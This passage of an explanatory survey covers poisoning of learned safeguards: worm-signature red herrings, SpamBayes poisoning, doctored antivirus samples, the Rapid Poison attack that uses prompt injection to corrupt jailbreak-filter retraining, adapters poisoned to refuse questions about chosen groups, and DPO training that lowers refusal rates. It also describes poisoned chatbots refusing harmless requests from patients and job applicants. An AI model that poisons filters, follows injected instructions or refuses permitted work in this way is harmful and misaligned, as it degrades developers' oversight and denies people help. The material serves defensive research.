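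In this model, the true signature is a fixed set of n tokens, all of which an attack must contain. For each genuine token, the attacker can add decoys that look just as plausible to the learner, leaving it with r candidates for each token and r^n possible signatures. Messages arrive one at a time. The learner classifies each message, then receives its label, which is always correct, and can revise its rule in any way. The attacker knows which algorithm the learner uses.

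In a simplified version of the argument, the attacker sends a message containing half the candidates for one token and all the candidates for the others. The message is an attack only if the included half contains the genuine token, and the learner cannot tell whether it does. In the worst case the learner guesses wrong, which halves the candidates for that token, and the attacker repeats the process with those that remain. The learner therefore makes log₂ r mistakes for each token.

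Venkataraman and colleagues also derived bounds for learners that may make only one kind of mistake. The last column gives these bounds for a worm with two genuine tokens and 200 decoys for each, so r = 201.

| Learner | Mistakes an attacker can force | Two tokens, 200 decoys each |
|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic learner | n log₂ r | about 15 |
| Any randomized learner, on average | ½ n log₂ r | about 8 |
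| No false alarms allowed | n(r − 1) misses | 400 |
| No misses allowed | r^n − 1 false alarms | 40,400 |

An existing algorithm called Winnow comes close to the minimum of 15 mistakes, with a bound of n(log r + log n), or about 17 here if constant factors are ignored. In the model of a spreading worm, 15 missed copies would lead to about 15,000 infected computers instead of 330,000. Most of the damage from red herrings therefore comes from requiring that the filter never raise a false alarm. Such a filter can safely discard a red herring only after an attack arrives without it, and the attacker can drop them one at a time.

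A filter that never misses an attack is at a disadvantage because it can learn only from false alarms, which are less informative than captured worms. A captured worm rules out every candidate token it lacks, whereas a harmless message shows only that it lacks at least one genuine token, not which one.

The bounds are weaker for exploits that look unlike normal traffic. Suppose a signature has ten tokens but at most five of them ever appear together in normal messages. If the filter only has to classify attacks and regularly occurring traffic correctly, it can block messages with six or more of the tokens. For learners that add up weighted tokens, the bound then drops from 10 log₂ r to log₂ r, or from about 77 mistakes to about 8 with 200 decoys per token. The bounds don't apply if the attacker can't make convincing decoys, for example because the learner uses properties the attacker can't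 manipulate.

The assumption that the true signature stays fixed favors the defender, because it is why the mistakes eventually stop. If the attacker could keep changing what counts as an attack, the mistakes might continue indefinitely.

### Turning the filter against harmless traffic

Red herrings help a worm get past the filter. Newsome and colleagues also described an attack that makes the filter block innocent messages, which is closer to steering the learner.

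The attack targets another version of Polygraph, which scores each token by how much more often it appears in worms than in normal traffic. The filter blocks a message if the product of its tokens' scores exceeds a threshold. A message can be blocked without containing every token, so ordinary red herrings don't help the worm. Instead, the attacker picks features that occur together in one kind of normal request and includes a random few of them in each copy of the worm.

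Suppose 5% of normal requests contain all ten of a set of features, the rest contain none, and each copy of the worm contains three. Each feature then occurs in 30% of worms and 5% of normal requests, so it multiplies a message's score by 6. Three features multiply the worm's score by 216, while all ten multiply a harmless request's score by about 60 million. The harmless request therefore scores higher unless the worm's genuine tokens together multiply its score by more than 6⁷, or about 280,000.

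When it does, any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks 5% of normal traffic. More samples don't help, because the learner's estimates for the individual features are already correct. The error comes from treating the ten features as independent evidence, although they always occur together in normal traffic.

The pool of normal traffic is a trusted anchor here, and it does reveal the conflict. Polygraph sets its threshold to keep false alarms in that pool below a chosen rate. If the imitated requests are more common than that rate, the filter lets the worm through. If they are rarer, the filter catches the worm but blocks those requests too. The 2005 experiments allowed false alarms on 0.001% of traffic, so an attacker could get a kind of request blocked if it made up less than one in 100,000 requests, and the filter would still meet its target.

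Newsome and colleagues analyzed this attack in theory but did not run it against a real system. They suggested that spammers could do the same with words typical of job offers, or with the jargon of a profession.

### Spam that made SpamBayes block ordinary mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, ran a similar attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from mail labeled as spam or legitimate, and they assumed that an organization retrains it regularly on all the mail its staff receive. Their attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and every attack message enters training correctly labeled as spam.

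SpamBayes starts by giving each word a score:

share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a colleague's surname that appears in five legitimate messages and no spam would score 0. Adding 101 attack messages that include the name would raise its score to 0.95. The same attack on a common word found in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages would raise its score only from 0.09 to 0.23. The attack therefore has the most effect on the scores of rare words, such as names and technical terms, even though SpamBayes makes the scores of words it has seldom seen less extreme. The filter then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most indicative words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it treats mail above 0.9 as spam and mail between 0.15 and 0.9 as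 "unsure".

An attacker can try to make a spam filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that people turn it off. One who knows nothing about the victim's mail can put as many words as possible in the attack messages. Nelson and colleagues tried this on a public collection of 92,189 emails, built partly from the archives of the energy company Enron. Their most effective practical list contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. It worked better than an English dictionary of 98,568 words because it included slang and misspellings. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, or 1%, the SpamBayes filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

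The 1% figure makes the attack look smaller than it is. At 2% of messages, the attack mail contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so a defender who counted words instead of messages would almost certainly notice it.

A more selective attacker wants to block one specific message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends spam full of competitors' names and products so that the customer never sees the competitors' bids. To test this, they picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack messages to a clean inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently than before. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified 32% of them.

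This attack steers the filter with poisoned samples that are correctly labeled. Victims have little reason to suspect it, because the rest of their mail arrives as usual and they never see the missing bid.

Nelson and colleagues tested two defenses. One of them, *Reject On Negative Impact*, trains a small filter with and without each new message and compares how well the two versions classify 50 other messages. Every message from the broad attack caused an average of at least 6.8 more errors on legitimate mail, while no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4. A simple cutoff separated all the broad attack's messages from the ordinary spam, though the test used only 120 ordinary spam messages and tiny training sets.

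The same defense failed against the selective attack. This attack targets emails that haven't arrived yet, in this case the competitors' bids, so tests on existing mail may not reveal the harm. A defender could include the bids in the test only by guessing what the attacker wants to block.

The second defense adjusted the filter's two thresholds to fit the scores after each retraining. Under the broad attack, the filter never classified legitimate mail as spam. But it labeled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attacker supplied only 1% of the messages, so users had to sort the mail themselves.

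### Antivirus companies and doctored files

Antivirus companies get many of their examples of malware from each other. They swap samples and send suspicious files to services such as Google's VirusTotal, which pools verdicts from many companies. A company that accepts these verdicts without checking them lets its competitors act as demonstrators.

Two Russian companies have acknowledged testing this trust. In 2010 Kaspersky Lab created harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies flagged them too. Kaspersky publicized the results to show that rivals were copying verdicts without examining the files. Boris Sharov, the head of its competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test, but had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean. Seven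 antivirus products flagged them, and a week later half of the products did.

In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that the company's antivirus program had quarantined the code that ran their printers. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's anti-malware research, found that someone had inserted bad code into a copy of the legitimate file. Microsoft had classified the altered copy as malicious, and its program then treated the original the same way because the two looked so similar. His team later found thousands of altered files. Avast found doctored network drivers, and AVG described about four waves of bad samples a year for four years, ending in early 2013. Kaspersky, which says it was also a victim, wrongly flagged files from the gaming platform Steam and two internet companies in November 2012.

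Responsibility for the attacks is disputed. In August 2015 Reuters reported accusations by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees, in a story that iTnews also ran as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. They alleged that for more than ten years, but mostly between 2009 and 2013, the company had secretly tricked competitors into flagging harmless files as malicious. They said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying his software. According to them, staff studied rivals' detection programs, inserted bad code into common files, and anonymously sent the altered files to VirusTotal.

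It is established that someone doctored the files, but the claim that Kaspersky did it is an allegation. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said its only such test was the public one in 2010, with 20 harmless files (Reuters counted 10). When Reuters later asked about leaked emails, Kaspersky Lab replied that they "may not be legitimate". The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Sharov, a competitor with little reason to protect Kaspersky, said it wasn't clear to him that the company had deliberately attacked anyone.

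The 2010 test relied on a false label, which other companies copied. Whoever made the altered files used a different method. If the code inserted into the printer file was harmful, Microsoft was right to call the altered copy malicious. But most of that copy was ordinary printer code, and it resembled the harmless original so closely that the program quarantined the original too. Batchelder started investigating only because customers had called, and he needed about six hours to find the cause.

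### The remedies proposed at the time

*Paragraph* recommended collecting bad samples from a source the attacker doesn't control. A red herring gets into the signature only if every sample contains it, so one independently produced sample without it would keep it out. For a worm, a defender who understood the flaw it exploits could write such a sample. But signature generators were meant for the first hours of an outbreak, when the attacker is often the only source of samples.

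Newsome and colleagues therefore thought it more promising to examine what a sample does. If the defender runs the vulnerable program and watches the worm take it over, the defender can tell which bytes caused this and discard the red herrings, which have no effect on the program. But every monitoring point then has to run the vulnerable software, whereas a pattern matcher only needs to see the traffic. For systems that rely on patterns alone, the researchers recommended algorithms with proven limits on the number of mistakes, such as Winnow.

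Using older traffic as the normal examples doesn't fully protect them from a patient attacker. In 2005, *Polygraph* suggested using traffic about a month old, so that an attacker with a new worm couldn't plant messages resembling it in the normal pool. A year later, Newsome and colleagues found that an attacker can plant distinctive but harmless messages before having any flaw to exploit, then build the eventual worm to share features with them. Collecting normal traffic at several sites, also suggested in 2005, at least forces the attacker to reach all of them.

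Leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare incidents and agree on a plan. AVG built filters for the doctored samples, but the main change was that companies stopped accepting a competitor's verdict as final. Security executives told Reuters that false alarms had become much less of a problem by 2015, partly for that reason.

Sharov advised companies to analyze every file themselves and to test each update against a large collection of clean files. Such a collection is a trusted anchor that protects the programs in it. Sharov admitted that Dr.Web still had false alarms because no company can gather all the clean files in the world. A widely used printer driver is likely to be in the collection, but a program one firm wrote for its own staff probably isn't.

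## Jailbreak filters and refusal training turned against harmless requests

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a chatbot to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Developers use filters to catch jailbreaks, but attackers keep finding new ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defenses within hours of release. The researchers proposed repairing the filter quickly each time an attack gets through, instead of trying to build one that withstands every attack.

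### From one jailbreak to a thousand

The repair has three steps.

1. A jailbreak gets past the filter. The developer finds it afterward, for example by having people or a slower model review the chatbot's answers.
2. A language model summarizes how the jailbreak works, then writes variants that use the same trick to ask for other harmful things.
3. The developer labels the variants as attacks, mixes them with ordinary harmless prompts, and trains the filter on the mixture.

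Peng and colleagues tested this on six kinds of jailbreak, including requests written in cipher and conversations that gradually lead up to a harmful request. They generated 1,000 variants for each kind. With one real example of each, the retrained filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average. It also cut the success rate of modified attacks, such as Morse code in place of a Caesar cipher, by 93.6%. When the researchers trained the filter on copies of the single example instead of variants, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used all the variants.

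The harmless prompts, which serve as a trusted anchor, came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues adjusted the filter's threshold to keep its overall refusal rate where it was before retraining. They also checked for false alarms on other WildChat prompts, and the false alarm rate rose only slightly.

Repairing a safeguard within days can interrupt an attacker who needs many answers over a long period, but it comes too late if a single answer is enough to do serious damage. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expects that an amateur working on biological weapons would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

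### What developers have said about using it

Anthropic introduced these safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites Peng and colleagues' method and sets a target of strengthening the filters within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak. Anthropic learns of jailbreaks through its own monitoring, contractors who watch public forums and black markets, and a program that has paid outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting them.

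Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier filter. It trained a new filter on variants of the older half of the prompts and tested it on the newer half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying a new filter could take days.

As a side effect, the retraining raised false alarms on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the filter had begun to block more general biology. Nobody had tampered with the data. Anthropic thought adding harmless examples of advanced biology would probably solve the problem.

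OpenAI has described a "rapid response loop" for the agent in its Atlas browser. Attacks from the company's own automated testing prompted one of the updates, which gave outsiders less opportunity to supply bad examples.

Rapid Response gives a lot of influence to whoever supplies the first example of a new attack. In Peng and colleagues' test, one jailbreak was the source of all 1,000 variants of its kind. If the developer waits for more examples, each has less influence, but the filter stays vulnerable for longer. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the method might find ways to exploit it.

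### Eighteen altered submissions

Huang, Chang and colleagues showed how in *Rapid Poison* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Their attacker can alter only the jailbreaks they submit, and has no access to the harmless prompts, the labels or the training process. Each altered jailbreak must still be a real jailbreak, or the developer would discard it. A separate model classified 97% of the altered jailbreaks as harmful, compared with 90% of the originals.

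The attack used *prompt injection*, putting text into a model's input that the model then follows as an instruction. This made the model that was supposed to write variants of the jailbreak write harmless questions chosen by the attacker instead. The system labeled these questions as attacks, as it does with all output from that step.

Half of the 6,000 training samples were harmless prompts from WildChat. The other half were variants of three kinds of jailbreak, with 1,000 variants made from 300 submissions for each kind. Each submission led to about 3.3 variants on average, so 18 altered submissions led to about 60, or 1% of the training set. The 1% is an upper limit because the injection didn't always work.

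This attacker controls no labels but still gets false ones into the training data. An auditor who reviewed the 18 submissions would find real jailbreaks, correctly labeled as harmful. One step later, the developer's own system mislabels a law exam question as a jailbreak.

Eighteen is small partly because a few hundred honest submissions filled the rest of that category. If the attacker had supplied the only known example of one kind of jailbreak, as in Peng and colleagues' test, that one submission could have determined up to 1,000 of the 6,000 samples.

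### What the retrained filter blocked

Huang and colleagues used Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta, and had versions of Google's Gemini write the variants. In one group of tests, they tried to make the filter block harmless questions in a particular format, such as JSON, HTML or YAML. These formats structure text for computers, and many programs use JSON to exchange data.

| Format the attack targeted | False alarms in that format | False alarms in the other four |
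|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 100% | 0% to 23% |
| JSON | 100% | 0.1% to 8% |
| HTML | 100% | 0% to 0.3% |
| YAML | 100% | 0% to 0.3% |
| Plain text | 91% | 0% to 2% |

Without poison, the filter raised almost no false alarms in any format. The poisoned filter raised false alarms at similar rates on a second set of exam questions that the attack hadn't used, so it had evidently learned to block the format and not just the particular questions.

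The attack also worked when it targeted academic subjects. The poisoned filters blocked 98% of harmless questions on professional law, 96% on econometrics, 75% on international law, 73% on machine learning and 47% on high school biology. The average was 77.8% for these five subjects and 4.7% for the others. The attacker didn't have full control over what the filter blocked, since the attack on econometrics also blocked harmless questions in related subjects such as machine learning.

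A third group of tests targeted product names. According to the paper's text, the attack on ChatGPT caused false alarms on 98% of harmless prompts that mention ChatGPT and 19% of those that mention its competitor Claude. A chart in the paper gives 95% and less than 12%. With a smaller training batch, an attack on Gemini blocked 98% of prompts about Gemini, but also 56% of those about ChatGPT and 47% of those about Claude. Every version of the attack affected nearly all prompts about its target, but the effect on competing products varied widely with the details of training.

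The results for general prompts are less clear. The paper's introduction reports false alarm rates of up to 88% with 1% poison, but its chart for four collections of ordinary prompts shows 39% to 50% with 5% poison. No table resolves the difference. Even the lower range is far above the 0.8% to 3.2% for a filter retrained on clean data.

Huang and colleagues also managed to induce the opposite error, where the filter misses real attacks.

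### How the filter learns the shortcut

In the attack on ChatGPT, the poisoned samples were ordinary WildChat prompts edited to include the product's name. The harmless half of the training set also came from WildChat, but few of its prompts would contain the name. The name was therefore the main difference between the poisoned and harmless samples, and the filter learned to treat it as a sign of an attack.

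Suppose that five of the 3,000 harmless prompts mention a product and all 60 poisoned samples do. Then 92% of the training samples that mention the product are labeled "attack", and the developer would need more than 60 harmless prompts about it to bring that share below half. A real filter weighs much more than one word, but the arithmetic shows why rare subjects are easier to target, as rare words were in the spam attack. WildChat protects the kinds of prompts that are common in it, but a few dozen poisoned samples can outweigh it for less common kinds.

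The attack became less precise when Huang and colleagues wrote the poisoned prompts in a style unlike WildChat's. The filter still blocked nearly every prompt about ChatGPT, but false alarms on prompts about Claude rose from 19% to 48%. The poisoned prompts now differed from the harmless ones in style as well as in the name they mentioned, so the filter learned a broader rule. A developer could make the attack harder to aim by keeping its harmless prompts private, but the attack could still do damage.

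### The same attack with correct labels

Huang and colleagues also tried the attack without injected instructions. They put the product's name into real jailbreaks, for example by adding it at the start or having a model rewrite the jailbreak to include it. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the filter blocked 9.5% of harmless prompts about ChatGPT, 6% of those about Claude and 8.5% of those about Gemini.

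This is a fairly direct test of a demonstrator who can only add irrelevant features. The effect was roughly a tenth as large as in the version with false labels, probably because each sample still contained a jailbreak, which already accounted for the label, so the filter relied less on the name. When the sample is a harmless question with the name added, there is little besides the name to learn from. SpamBayes was easier to mislead with correct labels because it scored each word separately, so a competitor's name counted as evidence of spam however obvious the rest of the spam was.

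### False alarms as a way to steer

Someone can benefit from making a filter block harmless prompts, even though they gain no forbidden information. Huang and colleagues give the example of a company whose competitor's name becomes unusable in a popular chatbot. An attacker could also try to cause so many false alarms that the developer has to loosen the filter, which would let more jailbreaks through.

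The second plan is easy to detect. Anthropic reported that an earlier filter was of limited use because it refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. A filter that blocked 39% of ordinary prompts would fail any reasonable check before release. The developer could keep the old filter, but that filter would still be vulnerable to the new jailbreak.

A narrow attack barely changes the average false-alarm rate. In Huang and colleagues' product-name tests with the smaller batch, the rate on ordinary WildChat prompts stayed below 1%.

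False alarms that no attacker caused could also hide an attack. Anthropic's own test had already produced more false alarms on biology, so a somewhat larger rise caused by poisoned training data might look like the same side effect. For its later model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity filters to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, which it calls a "safety margin". A security engineer who gets a refusal can't tell whether it comes from that margin or from a poisoned training sample.

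The developer could find a narrow attack by testing each subject separately and looking at the largest increase instead of the average. This wouldn't take many questions. Even in high school biology, where the attack was weakest, the filter blocked 47% of questions, so a test with ten of them would miss the attack only about once in 600 tries. The weaker attack with correct labels is harder to find. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, the developer would need 34 questions about the product for a 95% chance of at least one refusal. Both tests work only if the developer thinks to include the targeted subject, and the attacker can choose one that the developer doesn't test.

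### Defenses for the variant writer

Huang and colleagues tested two defenses. In the first, another language model inspected each submission for injected instructions before the variant writer saw it. It missed 10.3% of altered submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of unaltered ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 submissions to get 18 past the inspection. About 75 would be enough for the type it missed most often, which targeted programming tasks. Limits on who can contribute, and how often, would make this harder.

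A flagged submission contains a jailbreak that works, so the developer also has to decide what to do with it. If the developer discards it, the filter stays vulnerable to that jailbreak. Removing only the injected text is better in principle, but the inspecting model deleted the entire submission in 35% of the cases it caught and left traces of the injection in 56%.

The second defense replaced the variant writer with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. In the attack on professional law, false alarms fell from 98% to 0%. But Huang and colleagues wrote their injections by hand and did not adapt them to the new model. They cite other work in which stronger attacks got past SecAlign and several detectors, so the defense may not hold against a determined attacker. They also expect a model specialized in paraphrasing to resist injection better than a general one but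 write less useful variants.

Another option is to check the variants instead of the submissions, since harmless questions about law stand out among jailbreaks. But an automatic check could also remove good variants. The judge that Huang and colleagues used failed to flag 10% of the unaltered jailbreaks as harmful, because a good jailbreak is designed to look innocent.

People could read a sample of the variants. If 60 of the 3,000 are harmless questions, someone who reads 100 at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one. That might take an hour or two, about as long as Anthropic spends evaluating a new filter. Reading a sample would be much less effective against poison with correct labels, because each variant would still be a jailbreak and the reader would have to notice that one product came up too often.

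Huang and colleagues tested a reconstruction of the process built from public components, not Anthropic's own system, so it isn't known whether the attack would work on a filter in use. Before publishing, they told the developers they thought might be affected and got their approval.

### An attacker who also writes the refusals

A chatbot can also refuse requests without a separate filter. Developers train it to do this with examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025), the attacker controls both the request and the response in such examples. The attacker writes harmless questions about a chosen topic or group and pairs them with refusals. To target the refusals more precisely, the attacker adds similar questions about other groups, paired with helpful answers.

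Al Mamun and colleagues applied this to an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that change a model's behavior. People often share adapters online, so an attacker could upload a poisoned one. The training set had 10,000 samples, including 8,500 ordinary instructions and 300 genuine safety examples. The targets were men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. In a narrower test, they targeted only questions about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy.

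| Poison in the training data | Target | Model | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Average of the four targets | Llama 2 7B | 90.5% |
| 2% | Average of the four targets | Llama 2 7B | 68% |
| 2% | Broad target | Llama 3.1 8B | 72% |
| 0.2% | Party's healthcare policy | Llama 2 7B | 73% |
| 0.2% | Party's healthcare policy | Llama 3.1 8B | 76% |

In the tests with 12% poison, the models refused about 2% of questions on unrelated topics, and their helpfulness and safety scores stayed close to those of clean models. A narrow target needed a tenth as much poison as a broad one, because the model had fewer kinds of question to learn to refuse. For a narrow target, 20 poisoned samples in a training set of 10,000 were enough.

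Some of the refusals remained after later training. After Al Mamun and colleagues trained a poisoned model further on 1,000 questions and answers about cricket, it still refused 26% of questions about the Democratic Party and 27% of those about men. The rates were 19% for gamers and 20% for lawyers.

### Why refusals are easy to teach

Al Mamun and colleagues explain this with the KL divergence, here between the model's answers after training and its answers before. Suppose the model refuses a question with probability p, and the attacker wants to raise this to α. The smallest possible change, measured by KL divergence, is

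α · ln(α/p) + (1 − α) · ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

Raising refusals from 1% to 90% gives a divergence of about 3.8. Raising a particular false answer from one in a million tries to 90% gives about 12.1. The divergence increases further if the attacker also wants to change the relative odds of different answers within the new behavior. A model with safety training already refuses some requests, so the attacker only has to make it refuse in more situations.

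The comparison holds only if the model is initially at least as likely to refuse as to give the new answer. The paper presents a second condition as sufficient, that the new behavior changes the relative odds of answers, but this isn't enough by itself. If the model already gave the desired answer half the time, making that answer more common could take less change than teaching the model to refuse.

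In an experiment with 100 prompts, training the model to refuse took smaller updates than training it to give unfamiliar answers. This may help explain why several defenses failed. One removes the training samples that are hardest for the model to learn, on the assumption that poison will be among them. When Al Mamun and colleagues removed half the data this way, they eliminated only 48% of the poison, about as much as random removal would have. A classifier that inspects the adapter's weights labeled all ten poisoned adapters clean. A detector for unusual activity inside the model scored 5% to 13% on this attack, compared with at least 98% on more familiar ones.

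### Refusals to patients and job applicants

Al Mamun and colleagues then put poisoned models into applications. The first was ChatDoctor, a medical chatbot that asks patients for details such as their age and ethnicity. They added 1% poison during the model's earlier training, then trained it on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. It refused 23% of medical questions from patients described as South Asian. When they changed only the ethnicity, it refused hardly any of the same questions. In nine other chat applications, 1% poison led to refusal rates of up to 40% for the targeted group.

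The second test used a model to summarize CVs and then decide whether each applicant suited a job. The poisoned data trained it to refuse to summarize CVs from Stanford University graduates. With 1% poisoned data, the system rejected 27% of 100 Stanford applicants whose CVs fit the job, but only 2% when the same CVs named other universities.

A patient who gets a refusal knows that something went wrong, but the job applicants would see only a rejection. Because the model refused, its summary listed no qualifications, and the next step gave the applicant a low score. To an employer, the final decisions would look like judgments about merit, and the employer would have to compare rejection rates between universities to notice the problem.

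### What each attacker has to control

| | Huang and colleagues | Al Mamun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What learns from the poison | A separate filter | The chatbot itself |
| What the attacker supplies | Altered but working jailbreaks | Harmless questions with refusals, or a finished adapter |
| Where the false lesson comes from | The developer's variant writer and automatic labels | The attacker's own refusals |
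| Control over the good examples | None | Some, or all with a finished adapter |
| Amount of poison | About 60 of 6,000 samples, from 18 submissions | 200 of 10,000 for a broad target, 20 for a narrow one |
| Effect on the target | 47% to 98% of questions in a subject | 68% to 76% |

The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, because the models, targets and tests differ. But Huang and colleagues' attacker needs much less access. Anyone whose jailbreak reaches the developer could try the attack, including someone who only used the chatbot and was caught by its monitoring. The attack depends on a weakness in the variant writer, and it stopped working on law when SecAlign removed that weakness.

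Al Mamun and colleagues' attacker has to get false examples into someone's training data or persuade people to use a poisoned adapter, but doesn't need to trick another model into producing the examples. The attacker can also take part in *federated learning*, in which several participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server combines the results. When one participant in ten was hostile, the shared model refused about 59% of questions on the targeted topics.

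Reading the refusals is a strong check if the developer has the training data. In a set like that of Al Mamun and colleagues, with 300 genuine safety examples and 20 poisoned ones, reading 100 of the 320 refusals would almost certainly turn up a harmless question. They recommend reviewing refusals by hand but consider it impractical for large datasets. Someone who downloads a finished adapter doesn't have the examples, and can only ask the model questions and hope that one touches the topic the attacker chose.

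## Preference training that pushes a model away from rejected answers

Preference training can make a model more likely to give a bad answer, even though it pairs each bad answer with a better one for the model to move toward. Training can make both answers in a pair less likely, and the probability they lose can go to an answer that is worse than either.

### What DPO rewards

DPO is a shortcut for an older two-step method. In that method, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot to earn a high reward r, while a KL penalty with weight β keeps it close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues summarize how DPO merges the two steps in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026).

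1. The best policy under the penalty has a known form, π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · ln Z(x).
3. The reward model assumes that people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the subtraction.

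The loss for each pair is then

−ln σ( β · [ ln(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − ln(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] ).

At the start of training the model matches the reference, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. It falls whenever the chosen answer y⁺ becomes more likely relative to the rejected answer y⁻, even if both become less likely. If both start at 10% and the chosen answer falls to 1% while the rejected one falls to 0.01%, the bracket grows from 0 to 4.6. At β = 0.1, the loss then drops to 0.49. The loss has no term for the other answers, which together gain about 19 percentage points.

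*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log probability of the chosen answers while training reduces the loss. The paper calls this benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

The reference model constrains training only weakly. Pipano and colleagues proved that the same loss also follows from a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the training data. In the best solutions to that problem, the chosen and rejected answers both keep at most 1/e, or about 37%, of their original probability. The proof assumes that some answer outside the data would earn at least as much reward, which is very likely because the data usually contain only two answers per prompt.

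### No, Never and Yes

An invented example shows how the chosen answer can lose probability. A language model represents the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers) called its hidden state, and it has another vector of the same length for every token (a word or part of a word). It scores each possible next token by multiplying the hidden state and that token's vector entry by entry and adding up the results. It then converts the scores to probabilities by taking their exponentials and scaling them to add up to 1.

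Suppose the model has two dimensions and three tokens: No (1, 0), Never (1.2, 0.5) and Yes (−1, 0). The hidden state starts at (2, −2.8), which gives No a score of 2, Never 1 and Yes −2. The trainer prefers No to Never. If training can change only the hidden state, DPO moves it in the direction of No's vector minus Never's, which is (−0.2, −0.5).

| Total step | Hidden state | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
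|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −2.8) | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | (1.2, −4.8) | 82.9% | 9.6% | 7.5% | 0.64 |
| 10 | (0, −7.8) | 49.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% | 0.56 |
| 20 | (−2, −12.8) | 1.8% | 0.0% | 98.2% | 0.44 |

No and Never point in similar directions, but Never extends further in No's direction. Subtracting Never from No leaves a direction that points slightly away from No and toward Yes. Each unit of movement in this direction lowers No's score by 0.2, raises Yes's by 0.2 and lowers Never's by 0.49. At first No becomes more likely because it gains most of the probability that Never loses. Once Never has little probability left, No's probability falls as Yes's rises. The training loss falls throughout, so a trainer who watched only the loss would think training was going well.

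### From single words to refusals

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They asked each model to answer with one token whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained the model in the ordinary way on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten prompts.

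| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes, and variants of No |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Variants of Yes |

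When the rejected token meant the opposite of the chosen one, probability shifted toward variants of the chosen token. This shift is harmless because the variants differ from the chosen token only in a capital letter or a leading space. When the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning often gained probability.

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or the training before DPO. But displacement also occurred with a single prompt and one-token answers, which rules out interference between examples, and in models that had not gone through the earlier training.

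Razin and colleagues then trained two chatbots to refuse unsafe prompts. Each chatbot wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, the researchers marked it as the better one. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better answer. The chatbots already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals.

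DPO made both chatbots less safe. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on prompts held out for testing. Nobody was also trying to make the chatbots more helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

In most pairs, training pushed the model away from one refusal and toward a very similar one. As with No and Never, the two pushes largely canceled out, and what remained could push the model toward compliance.

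### A score for pairs that are too similar

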